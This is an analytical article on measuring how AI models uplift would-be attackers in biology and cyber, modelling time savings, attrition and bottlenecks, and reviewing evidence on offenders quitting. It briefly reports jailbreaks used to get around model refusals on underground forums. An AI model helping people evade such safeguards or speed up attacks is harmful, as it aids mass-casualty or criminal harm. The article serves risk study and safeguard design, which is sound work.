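# Time savings and reduced friction as misuse uplift

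## What uplift trials compare, and what an accuracy score leaves out

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much an AI model helps people with a harmful task. Researchers give a language model to some participants, withhold it from the rest, set everyone the same work and compare the results. Many of these trials concern biology, because AI developers and governments worry that a chatbot could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Testing the model on its own cannot settle this, because a beginner may fail to get the relevant knowledge out of it or be unable to use that knowledge in a laboratory. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who work on such trials for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, and describe the trials as increasingly informing decisions about AI.

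*Uplift* is the increase in a person's ability to do a harmful task that comes from having a model, compared with not having it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for people who run these experiments, says that existing definitions of the word contradict one another. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, count any gain in human performance. The UK's AI safety institute links the word to real-world harm, and OpenAI has used it for the change from one version of a model to the next. Even an agreed definition would leave "ability" ambiguous. It could mean getting the right result at all, or getting it with no more time and effort than a person is willing to put in.

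Most trials take uplift to mean getting the right result. This leaves out cases where people without the model do just as well in the end, but people with it finish sooner, with less drudgery or fewer mistakes. People disagree about whether the model adds any risk in such cases.

### How a trial works

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week laboratory trial with all the standard parts. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, and an independent statistician randomly assigned each to one of two groups. Random assignment is meant to even out talent, schooling and persistence between the groups, so that the researchers can attribute a difference in results to the model.

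The *internet-only control group* could use search engines, videos and papers but no language model. Firewalls blocked every known AI tool, including the AI summaries in search results. The other group had the same internet access plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Both groups worked on the same five tasks, which the researchers chose to represent the skills a more dangerous project would need.

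The scoring was blind. Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, but the staff who assessed their samples did not, because two couriers shuffled the samples from both groups together before handing them over. When the output is a written plan or answer, expert graders can mark it without knowing who had help, as they did in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024).

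Researchers also name an *endpoint* in advance, the outcome by which the trial will be judged, so that they can't pick out the most striking result afterwards. Hong and colleagues chose completion of a sequence of three laboratory tasks. In written trials the main result is more often the share of questions answered correctly, or a grade on an expert's marking scheme. All of these are *accuracy comparisons*, which compare the two groups' final scores or success rates without regard to how long or how hard anyone worked. In a typical example, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the main finding of each human trial since 2023, and most are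 accuracy comparisons.

The control group gets the internet because an attacker would have it too. A model that recites a fact from a public textbook may have told its user something dangerous, but the user could already have found it. Almost any chatbot would look alarming if it were compared with having no resources. One design principle of OpenAI's 2024 trial was that researchers should measure risk as improvement over existing resources. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives much the same reason for comparing models with the internet, which it calls "the most easily accessible alternative".

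### What equal scores can hide

In a hypothetical trial, both groups end with 80% of their answers correct, but the group with the model reaches that level in three days and the internet-only group takes three weeks. An accuracy comparison would show no uplift.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose expressing uplift as a ratio, *U*, which is the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. A value of 1 means that the model made no difference. Any measure of performance can be used, such as the percentage of correct answers or the number of items processed per minute. In the invented trial, accuracy gives 80/80, so *U* = 1. The work took 21 days without the model and 3 days with it, so for speed *U* = 7. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a safety trial should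 be large enough to detect. The same trial can therefore show no effect or an effect well above that threshold, depending on which measure the researchers use.

Vaccaro and colleagues regard such ratios as comparable across different measures, and arithmetically they are. But this does not show that a sevenfold gain in speed is as dangerous as a sevenfold gain in accuracy. How to weigh one against the other needs a separate argument.

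The result also depends on when the trial stops. If the invented trial had ended after one week, the model group would have been at 80% and the internet-only group lower, and the headline result would have been uplift. With a deadline, a difference in speed shows up as a difference in accuracy. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) come close to recommending deadlines as a technique in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They point out that if most of the control group can finish a task, a trial will fail to find uplift "even if it is occurring", and they list limited time among the constraints that could make a task harder. Zhang and colleagues instead gave participants up to 13 hours for the longest problems. A finding of "no difference in accuracy" therefore means little unless one knows how much time people had.

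An accuracy comparison leaves out *friction*, which is the time, tedium, confusion and failed attempts between wanting to do a task and finishing it. Measuring time alone doesn't capture all of it, because speed, tedium and failure do not reliably change together.

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with models succeeded at one task, growing cells in culture, about six days sooner than the internet-only group and in fewer attempts. Yet both groups reported similar effort and frustration on a standard workload questionnaire. The questionnaire covered the work in general, not that one task, so the contrast is a loose one. Still, faster success doesn't show that the work felt easier, and the participants' answers suggest it didn't.

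When a trial permits retries, the final success rate can also hide most of a difference in earlier failures. In a pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, three of the five volunteers with ChatGPT completed the whole procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. The pilot is only an illustration, because ten people are far too few to establish anything and the staff helped volunteers who got stuck. Volunteers complained that the model's long-winded answers slowed them down, so fewer failures need not mean faster work.

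Each part of friction therefore needs its own measure. To measure speed, researchers need to time the work, preferably separating active work from idle time. They have to ask participants how tedious the work was. They also need to count failed attempts and record the kind of mistake behind each. Anthropic did something similar in its trials of written plans, reporting the number of critical failures in each plan alongside its score. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) asks evaluators to measure recovery from failure as a separate skill from finding information or planning an experiment.

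Time records matter even to a researcher who cares only about accuracy. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that access to a model may motivate people to work harder and therefore score higher. Without a log of their hours, the researcher can't tell greater effort from greater ability.

### Convenience or capability

Saving attackers time or effort could increase harm in four ways. More people may complete an attack because fewer give up. Each attacker may make more attempts because each one takes less time or effort. An attack may succeed before defenders have time to respond. Attacks may also become cheap enough for people with little money to try.

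Any uplift that comes from fewer people giving up depends on two quantities that uplift trials seldom measure. *Attrition* is the loss of would-be attackers who give up before they finish. (Writers on trial methods also use the word for participants who drop out of a study.) *Persistence* is how long, or through how many failures, a person keeps trying.

A serious objection to counting time savings as uplift is that if the internet-only group eventually completes the task too, the model has supplied convenience and no new capability. Trials give the control group internet access for the same reason, so that they attribute to the model only what would not have happened without it. A person who could have done the task in three weeks was already dangerous without the model. And if the rest of the project takes a year, saving eighteen days on one step hardly changes when the project ends.

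Several researchers draw roughly this line. Romero-Severson and colleagues reserve the phrase "real uplift" for cases where a model enables a beginner to perform a complex technical task competently. Vaccaro and colleagues' ratio, *U*, can accommodate speed, but they single out the case where the person could do nothing without the model. The denominator is then zero, *U* goes to infinity, and they treat the result as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. *Principles and Guidelines* also warns that speed is tempting to measure but can improve without any real gain in human skill.

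The "anyway" in this objection holds only if the attacker would have kept going without the model. Hong and colleagues paid their participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and the average participant attended 37 of the 39 sessions. The internet-only group kept going partly because it was paid, which a lone attacker would not be. Anthropic lists "actor persistence" among the real-world factors that its written trials do not capture. However, a person intent on mass murder may be more persistent than a paid undergraduate. The objection holds against the first route to harm for someone who would never quit, but for someone who would have quit in the second week, the model made the difference between failure and success, even though the trial's final scores were equal.

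The objection also applies less easily to the other three routes. Even an attacker with endless patience can now make seven attempts in the three weeks that one used to take. Whether that matters depends on the attack and the defenders, and no trial of beginners answering questions will settle it.

### The worry in 2023

Concern about saved time is older than most of the trials. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the model in March 2023, reports that red teamers (testers who probe a model for dangerous behaviour) put a selected set of questions about weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. Research went faster with GPT-4, and in some cases it was "shortened by several hours without sacrificing information accuracy", the same pattern as in the invented trial. OpenAI described the model's ability to produce public but hard-to-find information as "a key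 risk driver", since it shortened research and put the findings into terms that a non-expert could follow.

The evidence for this was weak by later standards, because testers chose some questions and tried them on two kinds of tool, without randomly assigned groups or blind scoring. The same section also notes that GPT-4 made factual errors that could "sabotage or otherwise delay a threat actor", so OpenAI had reason to expect lost time as well as saved time.

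Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published four months later, described more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts. It concluded that models without safeguards could "accelerate a bad actor's efforts to misuse biology" relative to the internet alone. It separately listed the possibility that models would enable people to do things they otherwise could not, and judged both effects probably small at the time but growing fairly quickly. Anthropic also called for an experiment, repeated with each generation of models, to measure how much a model speeds up progress towards causing harm compared with a search engine.

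Some later trials, including OpenAI's in 2024, timed their participants, but accuracy remained the headline result. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described the worry as models reducing the "expertise, time, or resources" that a biological attack requires. They collected participants' best guesses at regular intervals, data that could be used to study speed, but their headline figure was a ratio of accuracies.

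## How a faster or easier path changes the number of people who finish

When a model makes a task quicker, people have less time to get discouraged, so more of them finish. The size of the increase depends on how long the task takes compared with how long people are willing to work on it.

### Finishing before giving up

Someone who starts a task eventually finishes it or gives up. Let *s* be the rate at which people who are still working finish, and *q* the rate at which they quit. Suppose, for illustration, that the task would take 12 months on average if nobody quit, and that people's patience lasts 2 months on average. Then *s* is 1/12 per month and *q* is 1/2 per month.

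Statisticians call this a problem of competing risks. *Competing risks and the clinical community*, an introduction for medical researchers, describes the two rates as "momentary forces" that draw a person out of the starting state and into one of two end states. With the rates above, six people quit for each one who finishes. If the rates never change, this holds in the tenth month as much as in the first, so one starter in seven finishes:

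chance of finishing = *s*/(*s* + *q*) = (1/12)/(1/12 + 6/12) = 14.3%

Now suppose a model cuts the average time to 6 months. The finishing rate doubles to 2/12, so three people quit for each one who finishes, and the chance of finishing rises to 25%. That means 75% more people finish, even though nobody has become more patient or learned to do anything new to them. Halving the time increases the number of finishers much less among patient people, as these illustrative figures show.

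| Average patience | Finish a 12-month task | Finish a 6-month task | Increase in finishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 14.3% | 25% | 75% |
| 12 months | 50% | 66.7% | 33% |
| 10 years | 90.9% | 95.2% | 5% |
| Nobody quits | 100% | 100% | none |

Under this formula, halving the time can at most double the number of finishers, and it comes close to doubling it only when almost everyone quits. The gain in percentage points is largest for people of middling patience, peaking at about 17 points when patience averages eight and a half months.

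The bottom row describes a trial in which everyone keeps going, as paid participants mostly do. With enough time, both groups reach 100% and an accuracy comparison shows no difference, even though the same time saving would increase the number of finishers by 75% among people with 2 months' patience. Such a trial can still measure *s* if the researchers record when each participant succeeds, but it can't measure *q*, which has to come from another source.

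Tedium affects the quitting rate, *q*. Suppose the task still takes 12 months, but the model removes enough drudgery that people will tolerate the work for 4 months on average, up from 2. The quitting rate is then 1/4 per month, and the chance of finishing is again 25%. The chance depends only on the ratio of patience to task length, so doubling patience has the same effect as halving the length of the task.

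Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, use a more general version of the same argument. They start from a "time-cost curve", *p*(*t*), which gives a novice's chance of success after investing time *t*. They combine it with *f*(*t*), the distribution of how much time novices are willing to invest. If novices make *a* attempts a year and each success causes damage *D*, the expected harm is

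*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Uplift is the expected harm with the AI assistant minus the expected harm without it. Suppose people finish at a constant rate *s* and quit at a constant rate *q*. Then someone who doesn't quit finishes within time *t* with probability *p*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*st*), and quitting times have density *f*(*t*) = *q*e^(−*qt*). The share of people who finish before they quit is the integral of *p*(*t*)*f*(*t*) over *t* ≥ 0, which equals *s*/(*s* + *q*).

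Clymer and colleagues assume that an assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attack requires, so all uplift in their model comes from saved time. They use the model to judge safeguards, which add time because users have to get around refusals. In their illustrative example, three months of evasion would turn a 6-month task into a 9-month one and reduce the share of people who finish from 25% to 18.2%. A developer who argues that this added time deters people has to accept that saving them time makes them more likely to finish. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false.

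### Failed attempts and successive stages

A model might also help by reducing mistakes. Let *p* now be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and *g* the chance that a person quits after a failure. Take 24 people, with *p* = 1/4 and *g* = 1/2 as illustrative values. On the first attempt 6 succeed and 18 fail. Of those who fail, 9 quit and 9 try again. The second attempt has the same odds, so successes and quitters again come in the proportion six to nine, and so on through every later round. In the end 40% of the starters finish:

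chance of finishing = *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*g*)

If the model raises *p* to 1/3, then 8 of the 24 succeed on the first try, 8 quit and 8 try again, so half of all starters eventually finish. If nobody quits (*g* = 0), everyone eventually finishes, with or without the model. Retries can therefore hide a difference in failure rates, as they partly did in the Los Alamos pilot.

Good troubleshooting advice could also lower *g*, because a person who understands why an attempt failed may be more willing to try again. With *p* still at 1/4, lowering *g* from 1/2 to 1/3 also raises the share of people who finish to 50%.

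Gains multiply when a project has several stages and people may quit during each. For example, if three stages each take 12 months on average and people have 2 months' patience at every stage, the chance of passing all three is 1/7 cubed, so about 29 of 10,000 starters finish. If a model halves the time at every stage, the chance rises to 1/4 cubed, and about 156 finish. People become 1.75 times as likely to pass each stage, which makes them 1.75 cubed, or about 5.4, times as likely to pass all three.

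Almost everyone still fails in this example. The gains multiply across all three stages only if the model helps at each one. If it helps at only one, the factor stays at 1.75. People with ten years' patience gain little even over three stages, with their completion rate rising from 75% to 86%.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) models the risk of cyberattacks by multiplying estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each required tactic, and the damage from a successful attack. Because the estimates are multiplied, a modest increase in each can raise the total risk more than a large increase in one.

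### When the model speeds up only a short stage

The *bottleneck* of a task is the stage that limits how fast the task gets done, or whether it gets done at all. Suppose a laboratory project takes 10 months, one for planning and nine for bench work, and a chatbot makes planning five times faster but doesn't help with the bench work. Planning then takes 0.2 months and the whole project takes 9.2, a saving of 8%.

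Computer architects know this as Amdahl's law. If a stage takes up a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *k* times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*) times faster. Here *f* is 0.1 and *k* is 5, so the whole project becomes 1/(0.9 + 0.02), or about 1.09, times faster. Even instantaneous planning would save only a tenth of the time. On this view, we can learn little about the danger of the whole project from a large speed-up in a trial of written plans.

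However, Amdahl's law is about total time, and the number of finishers depends on where people quit. Suppose first that people quit at a rate of 0.05 a month throughout the project. About 95% get through planning and 69% of those get through the bench work, so 65.7% finish. With faster planning, 68.3% finish. That is only 4% more people, so the objection holds in this case.

Now suppose that people quit during planning at a rate of 1 a month, perhaps because they can't work out where to begin, while the bench quit rate stays at 0.05. Faster planning then raises the share who reach the bench from 50% to 83%, and the share who finish from 34.5% to 57.5%. The number of finishers rises by two-thirds, although the project is still only 8% shorter.

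These invented quit rates favour the reply in one respect, because the same bench quit rate applies to people who got through planning only with the model's help and to those who would have got there anyway. If the extra people kept quitting at a rate of 1 a month, only a tenth of them would complete the bench work, and the share of starters who finish would reach 37.8%, not 57.5%. So it matters why people quit during planning. People who were committed but confused may do well once the model has cleared things up, but those who were never very committed will just quit later.

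In cybersecurity, AI may shorten the long stages themselves. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that the main cyber risk from frontier AI is that it could sharply reduce the money, time or expertise needed for stages that used to require a lot of it. For example, finding a previously unknown software flaw can take experts months. If AI shortens that stage, Amdahl's law places a much weaker limit on the total time saved.

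Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind look for bottlenecks using timelines of real breaches and experts' estimates of how demanding each phase is. They count effort, knowledge and the difficulty of repeating a step at scale as well as time, and they propose time to completion as one measure of what AI changes. Their approach is a better guide than total project time alone. But a stage can be demanding without being the one at which most attackers quit, and estimates of difficulty don't show where attackers quit.

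### Who the extra finishers are

If nearly all serious attackers would persist through months of tedious work, the number who finish rises by only 5%, the figure for people with ten years' patience.

Real starters are presumably a mix of casual and determined people. Suppose 1,000 people begin a 12-month task, of whom 990 are casual and will work for up to 2 months, and 10 are determined and will work for up to 10 years. A model cuts the task to 6 months.

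| | Finish in the 12-month case | Finish in the 6-month case | Extra finishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 casual people | 141.4 | 247.5 | 106.1 |
| 10 determined people | 9.1 | 9.5 | 0.4 |
| All 1,000 | 150.5 | 257.0 | 106.5 |

The number of finishers rises by 71%. Almost all of the extra finishers are casual, and determined people add less than one. If a casual finisher does as much harm on average as a determined one, expected harm also rises by 71%. If a determined finisher does about 245 times as much harm on average, the two groups contribute equally to the increase, and expected harm rises by 9%. At still higher ratios, the increase approaches 5%, which is the rise in the number of determined finishers.

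Casual finishers may be less dangerous, because someone with little patience for the preparation may not take much care over the attack, or may never carry it out. But a person can lose patience with a laboratory procedure without having second thoughts about killing people.

Some people who would have given up on a biological weapon without the model's help would have used another weapon instead. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, suggests that many potential attackers are unwilling to spend long on a biological weapon because easier methods exist, such as conventional explosives. If the model helps such a person finish a biological weapon, the harm it adds is the difference between the biological attack and the one they would otherwise have carried out. That difference could be very large if the biological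 attack starts an epidemic.

The balance between the groups shifts as a task becomes longer. If the same 1,000 people attempt the three-stage project, with each stage averaging 12 months, about 10.4 of them finish, and 7.5 of those are determined. If the time at every stage is halved, about 24.1 finish, of whom 15.5 are casual. Most finishers therefore come from the small determined group before the time saving and from the larger casual group after it.

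Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, found a similar crossover when they modelled a biological attack as a chain of steps. In their model, powerful actors are rare but more likely to pass each step. When the chain is long, the likeliest perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, the likeliest perpetrator quickly becomes a weak actor. Saving time raises the chance of passing a step rather than reducing the number of steps, but it also favours the weak, numerous actors. When the steps in the model differ in difficulty, the hardest is again the bottleneck that most limits who gets through.

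Righetti roughly estimates that people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics outnumber biology PhDs with laboratory experience by about 100 to 1. Among those who could succeed at the laboratory part of an attack, he puts the ratio at only about 5 to 1. He concludes that experts account for a significant part of today's risk, but that a tool powerful enough to help novices could change that greatly.

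Righetti also gives a reason to doubt that modest time savings would be enough. In the forecasts he collected, people who put in at least a year account for 63% of the expected successes among these graduates. He argues that to make a large difference, an AI system would probably have to speed novices up substantially within three to six months, because most would have stopped by then.

Writers on biosecurity disagree about which potential attackers deserve more attention. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes most of the risk to the many people and groups who would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Al Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who complain that focusing on a lone "virus terrorist" leaves states and terrorist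 groups under-examined. Time savings matter much more on the first view, since a state programme is unlikely to give up because a protocol is tedious.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models nine cyberattack scenarios and estimates that the AI systems of the time raised total risk in seven of them. The estimates showed no consistent tendency for AI to help low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse. They were tentative, but they are a reason not to assume that the casual majority always gains most.

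### What the formulas assume

A constant success rate implies that a few lucky people finish a 12-month task in the first week, which rarely happens in laboratory work. At the opposite extreme, if the task takes everyone exactly 12 months, while patience still averages 2 months and people quit at a constant rate, only 0.25% last long enough to finish. If the model cuts the task to exactly 6 months, 5% do. That multiplies the number of finishers by 20, compared with 1.75 under the original formula.

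The forecasts in Righetti's report suggest that the chance of success rises slowly at first and faster later. The median respondent gave a science or engineering graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months of effort and a 3.5% chance after six. If a model doubled the graduate's pace, three months of work would accomplish what six did before, and the chance of success after three months would more than quadruple. The constant-rate formula may therefore understate how much a faster pace helps impatient people.

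Quitting rates probably aren't constant either, which would make the increase in finishers smaller. Righetti's working assumption is that about half of the remaining attackers stop with each doubling of the time invested. He estimates that 16% of those who put in at least one month last six months and 8% last twelve, with a range of 2% to 30% for twelve months. If a task takes exactly 12 months and a model cuts it to 6, his central estimates imply that the number of finishers doubles, which is far less than a twentyfold increase.

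A group's quit rate can fall over time even if no individual becomes more committed. In the mixed population, each person quits at a constant rate, but casual people tend to leave first. If nobody finished in the meantime, about 2.5 of the 990 casual people and 9 of the 10 determined ones would still be trying after a year, and the group's quit rate would have fallen steeply.

The formula for failed attempts assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is a problem because people can learn. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) followed repeated attempts by grant applicants, entrepreneurs and terrorist organisations. The terrorism data covered 170,350 attacks by 3,178 organisations, and an attack counted as a success if it killed at least one person. Within runs of failure, the last failed attempt was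 generally better than the first, so the chance of success probably changed between attempts. Yet the runs of failure were longer than either luck or steady learning would predict.

Those who eventually succeeded had failed about as many times as those who never did, but their attempts improved and came closer together. Yin and colleagues explain this with a model in which some people build on earlier attempts and others keep changing things without getting better. Keeping the second group from quitting may only produce more failures. The study covered organisations and professionals rather than novices using a chatbot, but its finding undermines the assumption that everyone would succeed with enough time.

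If only some people could ever succeed without a model's help, the earlier percentages apply only to them. A model that enables others to succeed has added capability as well as speed.

It is even less safe to assume that the stages are independent. In the mixed population, 15% of all starters pass the first 12-month stage. Cubing that figure gives 3.4 finishers per 1,000 for the three-stage project, but the true number is 10.4, because determined people make up a larger share of those who reach the later stages. Multiplication also overstates the model's effect, giving a fivefold increase in finishers when the actual increase is 2.3-fold.

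Righetti makes the same point about skill. A surgeon who has succeeded at ten operations is probably better than average, and so has a better than average chance at the eleventh. For the same reason, Righetti raises his estimate of how many people who have shown they are capable in the laboratory would also overcome the practical obstacles outside it.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the two methods give very different results for one type of cyberattack. Multiplying estimates for the separate phases gives a 0.084 chance of completing the whole chain. Evidence about the chain as a whole gives 0.60 for an AI model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, about seven times as much. Linked phases would produce a gap in this direction, but so would phase estimates that were too low, and the paper doesn't establish the cause.

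Both formulas also hold the number of starters fixed, as do Clymer and colleagues, but an easier task may attract people who would otherwise never have tried. In his scenario with capable AI, Righetti doubles the proportion of non-PhDs who make an attempt in a given year. Doubling the number of starters doubles the number who finish, even if no one works faster.

Finally, the model may change how persistent its users are. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 168 people answered reading-comprehension questions, about half of them with AI help. The researchers removed that help for the last three questions, of which the people who had used AI solved 76% and the others 89%. The former AI users also skipped more questions, as former AI users had in earlier experiments with math problems.

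Skipping a reading question is very different from abandoning a project of many months. Still, an attacker could lose help in a similar way when the model starts refusing, or when the work moves from planning to the bench. In the example where faster planning raised the number of finishers by two-thirds, the whole gain disappears if the quit rate at the bench rises from 0.05 to about 0.16 a month, which would cut average patience there from 20 months to a little over six.

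## Evidence that would-be attackers give up

The completion formulas include a quitting rate, which nobody has measured for people who set out to cause mass casualties. The available evidence is about other groups: people who run small criminal businesses online, testers hired to break into networks, ordinary offenders such as burglars, and the few organisations known to have worked on biological or chemical weapons. Some of them gave up because the work was dull or difficult, while others kept going through years of failure.

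### Boredom in online crime

People involved in cybercrime often talk about their work in public, so researchers can sometimes learn why people stopped. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (Collier, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) draws on eleven interviews with people who ran or maintained "booters", websites that knock a target offline for a fee by flooding it with traffic. The researchers also searched an archive of more than 70 million posts from 25 underground forums and chat channels.

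The interviewees spent most of their time on maintenance. They replaced servers that hosting companies had shut down and answered customers who couldn't get the service to work. Some liked this at first because they could earn money while playing video games, but over time it wore people down. One operator "lost all motivation" after almost a year and left. A member of a chat channel got bored with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and deleted it.

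Collier and colleagues describe boredom that built up gradually once people had reached the limit of the money and standing the work could bring them. An individual can therefore become more likely to quit over time. In the mixed population described earlier, the group's quitting rate falls over time because casual people leave before determined ones. A real group could show both effects, and eleven interviews can't separate them.

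A few departures can badly disrupt this market. Many booters resell capacity from a handful of larger ones, and one operator got 70% of his attack power from other sites. Competent server managers are also scarce, and a booter that loses one can soon lose its customers. Collier and colleagues suggest asking "how boring and laborious can we make this work before people quit?" On this view, taking down websites is useful even if they soon reappear, because someone has to do the tedious work of setting them up again.

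The interviews and posts are good evidence that tedium makes some offenders quit, but they don't show how many. Collier and colleagues didn't follow a group of operators from the start and count who left. The earlier police interventions they cite made the work riskier as well as duller, so the effect of tedium alone remains unknown.

They also mention an argument from research on hacker culture that complicates the case for friction. Making a crime technically harder may attract people who enjoy a challenge or want the prestige of beating it, but tedium has no such appeal. If that is right, a model that takes over the tedious work may keep more people in crime than one that makes the crime technically easier.

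A would-be mass murderer may not burn out in the same way. Collier and colleagues expect burnout when people lack "strong cultural and political motivations" and have no more interesting or lucrative work to move up to. Someone who plans to kill for a cause has the motivation that booter operators lacked, and is also working towards a single event, whereas a booter operator faces the same chores for as long as the business lasts.

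Someone can also quit a tedious criminal job without quitting crime. Collier and colleagues discuss Marcus Hutchins, a programmer who ran botnets and a hosting service, got bored with both within a year, and dropped them to concentrate on improving his own malware. He later went into legitimate security work. Collier and colleagues regard him as an exception because few operators have the skill to move on to harder things. But one skilled person who does may cause more harm than many unskilled people would have caused if they hadn't quit.

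### Whether AI takes away the tedium

Much of the booter operators' routine work could have been automated, but according to Collier and colleagues, most groups lacked the technical skill to do it. A model that writes code could supply that skill and remove one of the reasons operators quit.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for changes of this kind. They collected 97,895 AI-related threads started on underground forums between November 2022 and December 2025, and closely read about 3,200. They found little sign that AI had helped beginners overcome the skill barrier. Beginners got more use out of ready-made scripts than out of a chatbot whose code they couldn't correct. People who could already program saved time, mostly on looking up errors and writing routine code, but lost some of it checking the model's output.

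Hughes and colleagues later extended the analysis to July 2026. By then many more forum members were using Anthropic's Claude for ordinary coding, but beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results. Some members also discussed AI agents, which mainly took over "boring" administrative work and ran bots. This is close to the work that drove booter operators out. Hughes and colleagues don't report whether anyone stayed in business longer because agents did this work.

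Some forum members finished a software project with AI and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Their main obstacle was finding customers, so completing a larger share of software projects did not bring a matching rise in profitable crime.

Forum users at first found jailbreaks easily (prompts that get around a model's refusals). After late 2024, they complained that working jailbreaks were scarce and usually lasted a week at most. Some turned to slower, less capable open models that they could run on their own computers. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough friction to hold back large-scale misuse, even when individuals can get around them fairly easily, but they don't think safeguards can deter motivated attackers.

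In some cases the friction created work for middlemen. In 2023 one seller offered AI-generated nude images of real women for $1 each. Hughes and colleagues take such services as a sign that safeguards kept ordinary users from making the images themselves. But the customers hadn't given up; they had paid someone with more skill, as a booter's customers do. A person attempting a biological weapon probably can't pay to get past the hard parts so easily, which makes friction a better defence against biological weapons than it is on the forums.

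Forum posts are a poor record of who gives up. Someone who tries a chatbot, fails and loses interest has no reason to post about it, and someone who succeeds may prefer to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues used a language model to look for threads in which someone had overcome a barrier. It labelled 106 threads that way, but the researchers read them and found that its specific labels were almost always wrong. The forums were also open to anyone, so the findings may not apply to closed criminal groups, let alone to people planning a massacre.

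### Obstacles that waste an attacker's time

Experiments can measure how an obstacle affects people's progress more precisely than interviews can. In the Tularosa Study, professional security testers spent a day trying to break into copies of a simulated company network with 50 real computers. For about half of the testers, the researchers added 50 decoys that looked like real computers in a scan but that nobody could break into. They also told about half of the testers that there might be deception on the network, whether or not it had decoys. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) compared the progress of 123 testers.

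| Measure of progress | Without decoys | With decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Real computers targeted, average | 32.0 | 22.8 |
| Detected attempts to use one well-known exploit on real computers, average | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Keystrokes, average | 10,564 | 8,734 |
| Testers who copied valuable files | 13 | 6 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, and the last narrowly missed significance. Testers also reported fewer successful exploits when decoys were present. Without decoys, unwarned testers averaged 8.4 and warned testers averaged 4.8. With decoys, the averages were 2.3 and 1.9. When decoys were present, just over half of the commands that named a specific computer named a decoy.

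The warning may also have slowed testers down. Warned testers took 175 minutes on average to aim an attack at their first real computer, compared with 129 minutes for unwarned testers, though this difference could be due to chance. Some warned testers went looking for the trick, and one later regretted having "wasted a lot of time looking for the deception". Where there were decoys, warned testers set off the first decoy alarm after about 12 minutes, and unwarned testers after about 21.

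The group that faced decoys without warning saw 3,015 failure messages for the well-known exploit, while each of the other three groups saw about 1,100. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the unwarned testers kept retrying because they blamed themselves or their tools. The difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to the relatively small number of occurrences. Still, the counts illustrate that failure can lead to more attempts rather than quitting, at least for a while. An AI assistant that recognised a decoy could save an attacker many of those attempts.

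The evidence on frustration is weaker. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues observed that deception made some testers slower and more cautious, but made others less cautious, "perhaps due to frustration".

None of this shows whether attackers give up, because the testers were hired for the day. They all had the same number of hours, so time wasted on decoys reduced what they achieved. A real attacker who can come back tomorrow may lose only the time. Whether the delay stops the attack depends on the attacker's patience and on whether defenders notice the intrusion.

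IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, is trying to develop such obstacles. Its ReSCIND programme began in 2023 and will last 45 months. The teams look for biases in attackers' decision-making, then design defences that exploit those biases. Ferguson-Walter, who manages the programme, argued in IARPA's *Using Psychology to ReSCIND Cyberattacks* that wasting attackers' time and effort would "delay and potentially thwart attacks".

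The experiments so far have been short. Charles River Analytics' *Context-driven Interventions through Reasoning about Cyberpsychology Exploitation* (2025) describes one with two one-hour sessions of simulated hacking per participant. SRI, another contractor, ran capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems, and separately gave questionnaires to more than 2,100 people. In a similar contest, *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense* (2025) found that players significantly favoured paths that researchers had designed to exploit the tendency to judge things by how typical they look.

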